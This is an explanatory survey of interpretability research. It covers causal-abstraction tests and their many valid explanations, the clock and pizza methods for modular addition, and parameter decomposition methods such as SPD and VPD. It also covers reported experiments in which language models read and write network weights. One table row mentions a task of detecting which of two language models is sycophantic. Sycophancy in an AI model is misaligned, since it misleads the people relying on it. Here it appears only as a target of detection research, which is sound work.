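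Networks often spread a variable over many units. Suppose one unit holds the sum of the tens digits plus the carry, and another holds the same sum minus the carry. The carry is then half the difference between the two units. To handle such cases, distributed alignment search applies an invertible function, the alignment map, to a layer's activations. It swaps some of the resulting numbers, then applies the inverse to get activations again. Gradient descent adjusts the map until the swaps give the outputs the algorithm predicts. The original method allows only rotations, which are enough to separate the digit sum from the carry in this example.

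### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation meets such criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to check every possible circuit.

First they looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is deleted, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every unit as a logic gate consistently with its activations. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 labelled circuits in total.

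The same activations of a single unit can support two labels. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If 0 counts as false and 1 and 2 count as true, the unit computes "or". If only 2 counts as true, it computes "and". The criterion accepts both labels unless the later units rule one out.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for groups of units where every swap had the predicted effect. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, and both fitted perfectly, with 159 successful mappings between them. (One can compute XOR as "either, but not both", for example, or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".)

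As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the number stopped falling at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

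These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Adding an unneeded unit to a working circuit gives another working circuit, and the same algorithm in two places counts twice. A circuit that computes XOR by itself also may not be the one that produces the full network's answer. But two algorithms passed every swap test on the same network, which is harder to dismiss. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the small amount of noise added to them, so few swaps could rule an algorithm out. A richer task might exclude more candidates, but Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to vanish in large models has to show why it would.

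### When the map contains the algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function at all. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
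- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces its own pattern of activations, a map can identify the input from the pattern and look up the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, the map can select a pattern that leads to the predicted answer. Because the map contains the algorithm, the network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce the output.

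Sutter, Minder and colleagues then trained such maps on language models. The models had to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With a neural network as the map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even for language models with random weights. These language models were never trained, so they can't have learned the algorithm. They also fail the fifth assumption, so the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

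The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and training doesn't always find it. On a different task, accuracy for one proposed algorithm stayed near 50%, apparently because the map was too small. In the experiment with names, a map trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with other names, evidently because it had learned something specific to the training names instead of a general variable.

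### Limits on the map

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the experiment with names, the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's actual ability during training much more closely than the accuracy of complex maps did. But this remedy assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, and there is evidence that they store some variables in other ways. A strict limit on complexity would miss those variables, and a loose one might accept any explanation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to resolve it.

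Even a linear map can recover a variable that the network doesn't use. Suppose the inert gender unit's activation is now −2 for a man and 2 for a woman. A second unit's activation is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the model writes "are" whenever the second unit is positive. The activations are then (−2, −1) for "The man next to the counter" and (2, −1) for "The woman next to the counter".

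Now suppose a map treats the sum of the two units as one variable and their difference as another. The sum is −3 for the man and 1 for the woman. Copying the woman's sum into the man's run while keeping his difference gives (0, 1). The second unit is now positive, so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". An algorithm in which the subject's gender sets the verb's number would give the same result, although the model never uses gender for that purpose.

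Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. The map combines one direction in the activations that separates the inputs with another that steers the output. They prove that an invertible linear map can combine them if both directions exist and each group of inputs is packed tightly enough along the first. Rotations can also combine them, under stricter conditions.

They produced the effect with gender and verbs in Pythia 1B, a small language model, and then tested a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a benchmark for interpretability methods suggested that it might compute a carry. They could not reliably find one using rotations. With a slightly more flexible map, they found two dimensions in which swaps changed the answer by ten, as predicted. But removing those two dimensions lowered accuracy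 only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

The small drop suggests that the model barely depends on those dimensions, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The researchers also used the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a carry would not do. The model may still compute a carry somewhere else.

Makelov and colleagues had earlier found a related problem, that a swap can succeed by activating a direction that is normally dormant. They considered such results illusions because part of the change lies in directions that don't affect later layers. Wu and colleagues replied that changing a variable the network really uses can also involve such directions. For example, suppose one unit holds the sum of the tens digits, another holds the carry, and a later unit adds them. Raising one of the first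 two and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't affect the later unit. Changing the carry alone is partly a change of this kind, even though the second unit does hold the carry.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues therefore object instead that the two directions of a parasite feature have no causal connection in the model's normal operation. They admit that this independence is hard to define precisely in a deep network. A practical check is to see where ordinary inputs lie. When they tested the model's real subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where an intervention produces plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output.

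### Simplicity and new inputs

Another remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Méloux and colleagues found that this didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments, and they question whether a single extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. For alignment maps, nobody has established how much more accurate a map must be to justify a given increase in complexity.

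Testing on new inputs is more useful, since it exposed the map that had memorised names. But it doesn't expose parasite features, which also worked on sentences and sums that the researchers had held back. The gender of a new subject still separates along the same direction, and the number direction still steers the verb. New inputs are therefore a good check against memorisation by the map, while ablation is a better check on whether the network depends on the variable. (Adversarial ablation, a harsher version of this check, is part of a method for splitting weights into separate mechanisms.)

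Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also have to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. This would exclude circuits that work in isolation but contribute little in the full network.

### The clock and the pizza

Two networks that always give the same answer may compute it differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), small transformers learned addition modulo 59. The standard ones appeared to use the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock because it places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. The clock requires multiplying a quantity that depends on one number by a quantity that depends on the other, which attention can do. When the researchers made attention the same for every input, the networks still learned the task, but with a different method, called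 the pizza.

The pizza method averages the two positions on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies towards 3, as does the midpoint between 1 and 5. The midpoint between 8 and 10 lies on the opposite side, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying the midpoint's line. Treating the two ends of a line alike requires an absolute value, which relu units can easily compute.

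The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums differ. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones give a weak signal. The networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

For the frequency w, the two methods give a candidate answer c these scores:

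clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest for the correct answer, so the final answers agree. But the pizza score also depends on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention and compared its scores with the two formulas. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the clock formula for about 75%. Some other networks they trained fitted neither description.

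Later researchers disputed the distinction. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and re-examined the two models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both models, the sums entering the hidden units for a given frequency formed the filled disc that averaging produces, with over 99% of the variation in two dimensions. The team concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly describes both networks as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

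This evidence concerns what enters the hidden units, before the relu. It casts doubt on the account of how the network produces the waves that Nanda and colleagues measured after the relu, but it doesn't contradict those measurements. The two published models also still differ measurably. On Zhong and colleagues' scale, where 0 means that the correct answer's score depends entirely on the difference between a and b, the pizza model scored 0.17 and the clock model 0.85. The dispute is therefore partly about which differences make two computations different algorithms. Both networks represent numbers as angles and combine several frequencies, so the same description fits both at that level of detail.

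### What "this network runs algorithm A" can mean

A claim that an explanation fits a network is incomplete unless it specifies the map between them, the inputs, the interventions and the amount of error allowed. *Position* (2026), a position paper, asks researchers to state such assumptions openly. For experiments that copy activations, these include the assumptions that the tested parts account for all the causal routes and that copying doesn't activate a normally dormant route.

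In its weakest sense, the claim that a network runs an algorithm means only that the two give the same answers. By that standard, a network that uses the pizza method also runs the clock algorithm. A stronger claim is that swaps under a stated kind of map have the predicted effects, including on inputs not used to fit the map. This is enough for someone who wants to predict or control the output. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations can coexist for such purposes, as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics do.

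The strongest claim is that the network uses the algorithm's variables during ordinary runs. This also requires evidence that removing those variables disrupts the behaviour, and that ordinary inputs already differ along the direction that steers the output. The distinction matters when conditions change. For instance, if noise disturbs the activations, the pizza method should fail first on nearly opposite numbers, a weakness the clock method doesn't have.

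Two other papers try to make these claims more secure. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends keeping the groups of units separate, testing for causal influences that the map ignores, and changing several variables at once, but acknowledges that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing search method can recover a valid abstraction without a human proposing the algorithm first. The proof assumes that many low-level variables play similar roles, so that a few factors can summarise them. The paper tests the method on simulated systems with a known answer, but its evaluation on a trained arithmetic network could only be qualitative.

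According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, if an invertible translation turns one model into an equivalent one, an abstraction of the first carries over to the second. A true claim about the algorithm a network runs therefore stays true if its hidden units are renumbered.

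## Splitting the weights into separate mechanisms

Parameter decomposition tries to split a network's weights into parts that do separate jobs. Unlike interchange interventions, which check whether a network's activations behave as a proposed algorithm predicts, it doesn't require anyone to say in advance what the jobs are.

Most earlier attempts to find a network's separate mechanisms analyzed its activations. Sparse dictionary learning, for example, expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. This can show that a model's activations represent an open bracket, but not how its weights detected the bracket or how later weights use that information. The *VPD Explainer* from Goodfire, the company behind much of the work on parameter decomposition, gives this limitation as the reason for studying the weights themselves.

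A transcoder comes closer to describing a computation. It replaces an MLP block with a much wider one, trained to give the same output with only a few of its hidden units, called latents, active for any token. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that the replacement may compute that output differently from the original block. An engineer who understands the transcoder still doesn't know which of the model's own weights to change. Larger transcoders also tend to split one general latent into several narrow ones. At the extreme, a transcoder could have one latent for every training example, making it a lookup table.

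### Rank-one parts

Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of outer products:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_CV_Cᵀ

Each term is a rank-one matrix called a subcomponent. V_c is the direction the subcomponent reads from the incoming activations, and U_c is the direction it writes to the output. These correspond to the key and the value in an associative memory. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The subcomponents add up to the original weights, and the sum of any selection of them is also a set of weights that the same architecture can run.

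The inputs a layer receives, rather than its weights alone, determine which split of its weight matrix is better. For example, the matrix W with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) can be split in two ways. The keys k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0, 1) split it into a part with the rows (2, 0) and (1, 0) and a part with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). The keys a and b split it into a part with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2) and a part with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose the layer only receives multiples of k₁ and k₂. For k₁, the first split needs only one part, which returns (2, 1), because the other returns zero. The second split needs both parts, which return (1, 2) and (1, −1), because only their sum is correct. A method that minimises the number of parts needed therefore selects the first split. If the layer only received multiples of a and b, the method would select the second.

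However, one can lower the number of needed parts by cheating. Suppose the layer also receives (1, 1), for which the first split needs both of its parts. One could add a third part with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), which returns the correct answer, (2, 4), by itself. A fourth part with the rows (−1, −1) and (−2, −2) would keep the total equal to W. If we count only the third part as needed for (1, 1) and the fourth as needed for no input, every input needs just one part, and its output stays correct when all the other parts are removed at once. But the third part is made up to give the answer for a single input, and the fourth is there only to cancel the third.

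The cheat fails when we remove other combinations of the supposedly unneeded parts. For k₁, removing only the fourth part gives (3, 3) instead of (2, 1). Parameter decomposition therefore requires that the output stay the same when any combination of the unneeded parts is removed, wholly or partly. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same argument about an entire network, where without this requirement someone could invent a separate part for every training example.

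To apply this rule, recent methods give each part a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each token. They then multiply the part by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while a part with g = 0 can have any strength. Training adjusts the parts and the importances so that the output stays the same for every choice of r, and a penalty keeps the importances as low as possible.

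### From attributions to adversarial ablation

The first method of this kind was attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It used gradients to estimate how much each part contributed to an output, kept the k parts with the highest estimates, and trained them to reproduce the output by themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists three faults in APD. Every part was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a great deal of memory. Researchers had to choose k in advance, and a bad choice ruined the result. Gradient estimates of importance are also often wrong.

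Their replacement, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses rank-one parts, which take much less memory. It also trains a small network to predict the importances, so nobody has to choose k. It checks these predictions by removing unneeded parts in random amounts. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks used to test APD, and in two harder ones that APD could not handle.

Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. The original method could give both occurrences of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" the same importance, although the second matters more for what comes next. They added a small attention step so that a part's importance could depend on the other tokens.

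They first decomposed a two-layer transformer whose task was to find an earlier occurrence of a special token and repeat the token that came after it. Of the model's six query, key and value matrices, five needed one part each, and the sixth, which has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, needed 11. The parts formed the expected two-step circuit, in which the first layer marks the token that follows the special one and the second layer finds the marked token and copies it.

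Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small into 96 parts using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. Suppressing one direction in the first MLP block, which was active on "Woods", made "golf" much less likely and had little effect on the Bryant sentence. For Bryant, they had to suppress two directions, one for each of his names. When asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still output "Tiger Woods", so the edit weakened the link from Woods to golf but not from golf to Woods, like the edits to single facts described earlier.

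They suggest they may have found where the network stored these facts. Removing an existing direction is better evidence of storage than writing in a new answer. But the first block may only help the model recognise Woods, and later layers may supply his sport. Testing other facts about him would help distinguish these possibilities.

Bushnaq, Braun and their co-authors (2026) found that removing parts at random was too weak a test. In SPD-style decompositions of language models, they could find combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal made the output worse than random guessing, but random sampling almost never finds such combinations. Their new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore uses gradient ascent to search for the most damaging removals and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

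VPD also penalizes parts that are needed often. If two unrelated circuits write to the same direction U, their sum, UV₁ᵀ + UV₂ᵀ, equals U(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ, which is still rank one, so a single part could hold both. The penalty is slightly higher for one part needed for half of all tokens than for two parts needed for a quarter each, so training tends to put the circuits in separate parts.

### A decomposed language model

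Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and each token needed 205 on average.

The table shows how well the parts reproduce the model's ability to predict text. Its last column gives the share of the original training the model had completed when its loss equaled that of the parts.

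| Parts left in the model | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed parts, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed parts only | 2.94 | 12% |

The needed parts alone predict text about as well as the model did early in its training. The loss is lower when random amounts of the other parts remain, so the supposedly unneeded parts still contribute to the predictions.

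The adversarial search, which looks for the worst removals, does far more damage. On a scale where 0 means no change from the model's original predictions, the difference was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching. It rose to 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320, so the decomposition fails by a strict standard.

But full robustness might be too strict a requirement. Suppose 1,000 unneeded parts each shift the score of a word by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Their effects cancel out, and removing a random selection changes the score little. A search that removes only the downward ones raises the score by 5. When the researchers evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same removals for a whole batch of texts to stop it from exploiting such noise. They don't know how much robustness to require.

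### Comparison with transcoders

When the researchers replaced all four MLP blocks at once, VPD raised the loss less than ordinary transcoders with a similar number of active units did. But those transcoders were trained to match each block's output, while VPD was trained to match the final output. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD lost its general advantage. For example, some transcoders with 16 active latents per block raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

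These transcoders worked only under the conditions they were trained in. During training, some always received the original model's activations as input, even when transcoders had replaced the earlier blocks. When they received activations that contained the earlier transcoders' errors, they raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 under all the conditions tested. This is good evidence that VPD's parts depend less on the test set-up, but it doesn't show that they match the model's computation in every detail.

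VPD's parts also did not split into ever narrower ones when more were available. As the researchers raised the number available from half to four times the usual amount, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, by contrast, the number of latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the transcoder's size. When the researchers compared a small transcoder with one eight times larger, 57% of the small one's latents had more than one close match in the large one. The equivalent figure for VPD was 2.7%.

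To check whether VPD parts had coherent roles, the researchers showed a language model several texts that needed the same part and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The model did about as well with VPD parts as with the latents of ordinary transcoders, provided the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but several heads may share a computation. VPD splits the query and key matrices of an entire layer, so a single part can have weights in all of its heads. In each head, the score that determines how much attention a token with vector x pays to a token with vector y is then a sum over pairs of parts:

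score = Σ_{c,d} (V_cᵀx)(U_cᵀRU′_d)(V′_dᵀy)

Here c runs over the query parts and d over the key parts, whose symbols have primes. The first factor measures how strongly x activates a query part, and the last measures how strongly y activates a key part. The middle factor measures how well the two parts match in that head, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens.

One head in the second layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and others do the same to a lesser extent. The researchers traced this behaviour to one query part and one key part, each needed for more than 96% of tokens. The two match strongly for nearby tokens in several heads. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query part had almost no visible effect. So this one part supports a behaviour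 shared by several heads, which a study of separate heads would have described once for each head.

The same query part also works with a key part that is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads. A third pair, concentrated in two heads, responds to "it" followed by a verb such as "is" or "seems". This pair makes mistakes, because a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

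### Why six parts are not enough

The researchers also traced predictions through the whole model. After "The princess lost", it gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the parts needed for this one prediction and found that six could produce it by themselves, along two paths:

- On the first path, the first MLP block reads "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the position of "lost".
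- On the second, the third MLP block recognises the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

With only these six parts, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. By the usual standard of sufficiency, they are a circuit for the task. But when the researchers restored some of the other parts in the worst way they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six parts can produce "her" on their own, but other parts of the model can override them.

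When the researchers required the selection to withstand such a search, it grew to 150 parts. Even then, the worst case lowered the probability to 0.443, so some relevant parts were probably still missing. The six-part circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which is another warning sign because a faithful account should reproduce the model's uncertainty. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the same problem affects much of the earlier research, which rarely tested its circuits against adversarial removals.

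The circuit for "The prince lost" also has six parts, but they are less specific to one gender. Running the princess sentence with only these six parts gives "his". The model may therefore predict "his" by default and switch to "her" only given specific evidence. The full model also predicts "his" after "The princess lost" when the part that brings the female information to the output is removed, which supports this explanation.

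In the second case, the model has to close the angled bracket in "< u , v >". After "v", it gives ">" a probability of 0.547. A selection of 158 parts withstands the adversarial search. Removing the two MLP parts that contribute most to the prediction lowers the probability to 0.046. The model then favours other closing symbols such as ")", so it still predicts a closing symbol but no longer the correct one.

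Attention in the second and third layers brings the information from "<" to "v". The second layer brings some information about the bracket, which triggers a third-layer query for an opening bracket. Removing the selected parts that write the third layer's attention output lowers the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raises that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279.

A weight-sparse model closed quotation marks with a circuit of 12 nodes. The tasks and tests differ, but the contrast suggests that an explanation can be much more complicated when a model wasn't trained to be readable.

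### An edit made by hand

If a part is a separate mechanism, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part in the third MLP block that is active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and largely inactive on other colons. They kept the direction it reads and replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

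They compared this edit with LoRA adapters, small low-rank weight differences that engineers train and store separately from the model. They trained the adapters to produce the same change with as few side effects as possible. An adapter trained on 10 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit on text near emoticons, but more on text in general. One trained on 947 examples had fewer on both. The adapters also benefited from the decomposition, since the researchers used the chosen part to find the training examples.

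The edit shows that researchers can use a part to change the model's behaviour as intended without training on examples of the new behaviour. But they picked the task because a few parts seemed to be used only for emoticons. Other parts were less specialised. For instance, one of the parts that carry the information that the princess is female is also active in apparently unrelated scientific texts.

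### Size, cost and choice of data

The announcement of VPD, as narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". But the results so far come from small models, and the method takes considerable compute. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it analyses. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that larger models will need larger prediction networks, and probably better methods of searching for harmful removals.

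The method also depends on different inputs needing different parts. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant expected the method to have trouble separating circuits that the model uses on every token. The same problem would arise with the matrix W if every input were a different mixture of k₁ and k₂. Nearly every input would then need both parts under either split, so the data would no longer favour one split over the other.

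A small dataset creates the opposite problem. When Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 using only two sentences, most of its weights were unnecessary, and they found that training could use these weights to build new circuits that the original model never had. They reduced the risk by decomposing only some of the layers at a time during training. Decomposing a model on selected texts may still let researchers study one behaviour with little compute, but the results will omit parts that the texts never require.

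Repeated runs on the same data don't give the same parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues matched each part with the most similar one from a run with a different random start, the average similarity was 0.28, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts. The directions that the parts read or write, compared separately, had similarities of about 0.5, compared with about 0.8 for those of ordinary transcoders. As with other explanations of networks, several decompositions may fit equally well. The researchers think it quite possible that there is no single correct set of mechanisms, and they note that one must first accept that real networks contain such mechanisms.

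### Parts of a program, not steps of training

A successful decomposition mainly supports reading the weights as a program. Each part specifies an operation that adds something in one direction when the activations point in another, and the importances show when the network needs that operation. A part can also count as a stored item if it links a particular cue to a particular answer, as the direction for Tiger Woods may do. But even a perfect list of parts would not be a complete program, because it would leave out how the parts interact in the nonlinear steps. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how strongly the parts influence one another on particular prompts, but those influences alone are not enough to compute the model's output.

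The parts give no definite information about training history. The method uses only the finished weights and a sample of inputs, so it would split two layers with the same W and the same inputs in the same way, even if they had learned different pairs. The parts also don't correspond to individual training updates, since an update can change many parts and thousands of updates can contribute to the same part.

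With a training log, researchers could describe each update by the parts it strengthens, weakens or changes, which might show what the model learned at that step. Bushnaq and colleagues propose this, and also suggest decomposing the weight difference left by fine-tuning. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, tried something related with the same 67-million-parameter model by restricting training to chosen parts. It got better results when it trained just the one part whose label mentioned only German. This is a single informal case, but it suggests that the parts could help engineers control where new training changes a model.

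## Language models that read and write weights

Parameter decomposition takes a great deal of computation and needs a sample of the network's inputs. A general-purpose language model that could read the weights and explain them would be simpler to use. On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, claiming that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, can read and write the weights of other networks directly. Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování* reports that the MIT team also released complete logs. Within days, other researchers were repeating the experiments and disputing what they meant.

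### What Astra had to work with

Astra's access differed widely between experiments. In some, it received only text (the weights, or a game's rules and source code) and had to answer in a single reply. In others, it could analyse the weights with Python, and in a few it could also run the network a limited number of times. The results below come from the summary in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026).

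| Access | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Name the games that four networks play | 4 of 4 |
| Text only | Name the shapes that three image generators draw | 3 of 3, but it drew filled shapes as outlines |
| Text only | Repair a network whose simulated car stalls at a ramp | Success in all 1,024 test runs, with 3.5% of the weights changed |
| Text only | Write a network that plays Breakout | 517 points, against 25 for a trained network |
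| Python | Find the attention heads that copy earlier text in three small language models | Exact for all three |
| Python | Tell which of two language models is sycophantic | 0 of 4 |
| Python and attention patterns | Tell which of two language models is sycophantic | Right for all three pairs |
| Python and up to 50 batches of runs | Write a network that plays Go | Beat a trained network of the same size |
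| Python and up to 50 batches of runs | Improve the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | From 7.9% to 48.1% on the MATH-500 test |

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the critic Matthew Honnibal counted only three experiments that worked from raw weights alone. He presumably left out Breakout, which starts from the game's rules. Every experiment on a language model used Python, and most tasks had only one to four attempts.

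The Breakout comparison is weaker than it looks. The score of 25 came from a network of the same design that the MIT team trained for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Goworek and colleagues point out that a well-tuned PPO network has reached about 679 on the same game, though perhaps under different scoring. The MIT team's 500-million-step networks beat Astra's on the other two games, 55 to 53 on Asterix and 89 to 53 on Seaquest.

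### Networks written as programs

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days repeating and extending the experiments. Astra's new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To check whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data, they also asked it for networks to play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout. These networks averaged 515, while the network for the ordinary game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on the two versions.

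They then asked several models to write the same strategy as Python code and as network weights. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its network scored only about 31. Astra's networks score half to two-thirds as high as its programs. So models could devise a good strategy before they could express it in weights, which suggests that the new ability is translation. Tracr mechanically translates programs in a formal language into weights, whereas Astra starts from a description of a game.

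The weights look designed. In the MIT team's Breakout network, only 815 of 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only six of the 32 units in the first layer do anything. Two of them track which way the ball is moving, and the other four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Its incoming weights range from the hundreds up to 1,000, so its units behave like switches. For example, if a unit multiplies the distance between the paddle and the landing column by 1,000, a distance of one column outweighs any small signal. In a network trained with PPO, nearly all the weights are nonzero and a typical one is about 0.08.

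Goworek and colleagues tested whether the network is a program by separately asking Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate it back into Python. The models had the game's rules and could analyse the weights with code, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both Python programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also noticed that the network ignores the bricks.

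The models appear to have done more than write a sensible Breakout player, because they also decompiled much worse networks, including two that scored 14 and 1, and matched them in every state tested, mistakes included. They also reproduced the outputs of Astra's network when they knew nothing about the game. This agreement is far closer than the 90% that Huang and colleagues required of their decompiled transformers.

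Astra did much worse when there was no obvious program to translate. Goworek and colleagues asked it to write a classifier for handwritten digits, with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, without seeing any images. Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and regions of ink, then matched them against several imagined forms of each digit. Its three networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 97% for training the same architecture. They recognised at least 74% of zeros and ones but at most 23% of nines. When asked to classify digits rotated by a quarter turn, Astra wrote networks that did as well on rotated digits as the earlier ones had on upright digits, but did badly on upright digits. It was therefore adapting general knowledge of how digits look rather than copying a known network.

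### Facts written as a table

Weights that a language model writes can also store facts. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked three language models to build a network that answers science questions with four options. The models saw only ten questions with answers and could not use gradient descent. When free to choose the architecture, each model wrote a large table of mostly zeros with one fact per row, such as that hollow bones make birds light enough to fly.

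In simplified form, the score of an option c is

s_c = max_i (k_iᵀq)(k_iᵀo_c)

where q lists the concepts in the question, o_c lists the concepts that only the option mentions, and k_i is the row for fact i. A fact counts only if it matches both the question and the option. Asked which adaptation helps a bird fly, one such network gave "hollow bones" a support of 70 from its best fact, while the best facts for the wrong options gave 13 to 22.

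The first network that Claude Opus 5.5 designed, a table holding 4,288 facts, answered 50.8% of the questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%. When Claude had to write weights into a small transformer instead, it reached only 36.1%. Deleting one written line from the table changed, on average, about one answer out of 3,530. Claude achieved this almost pure form of Winograd's modularity by giving each row its own meaning. The readable table is much less capable than a pretrained language model of ordinary design, which reached 82.1% after fine-tuning on the task.

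### Where things were on the board

Reading a trained network is a different task because nobody chose what its weights mean. Goworek and colleagues repeated the MIT test on the four game-playing networks, each with about 17,000 weights. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts, but did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix. The models were therefore using the weights, though much of the information they used can be seen without a language model.

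The networks receive a 10-by-10 grid, with separate inputs for the agent, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt says which inputs are which. For each input j, one can compute the overall size of the weights that leave it:

n_j = √(W₁j² + W₂j² + … + W₃₂j²)

A plot of these sizes on the grid shows the paddle's row in Breakout and the corridors of the maze in Pac-Man. The weights of an input that is never active stay small, like those of the pixel that was never lit, so the map shows where each kind of object appeared during training.

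To find out whether Astra read more than this map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own:

- In one, the agent is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets.
- In another, a version of Whac-A-Mole, moles appear in nine holes, and the agent hits one by walking to it and choosing the action that normally does nothing.
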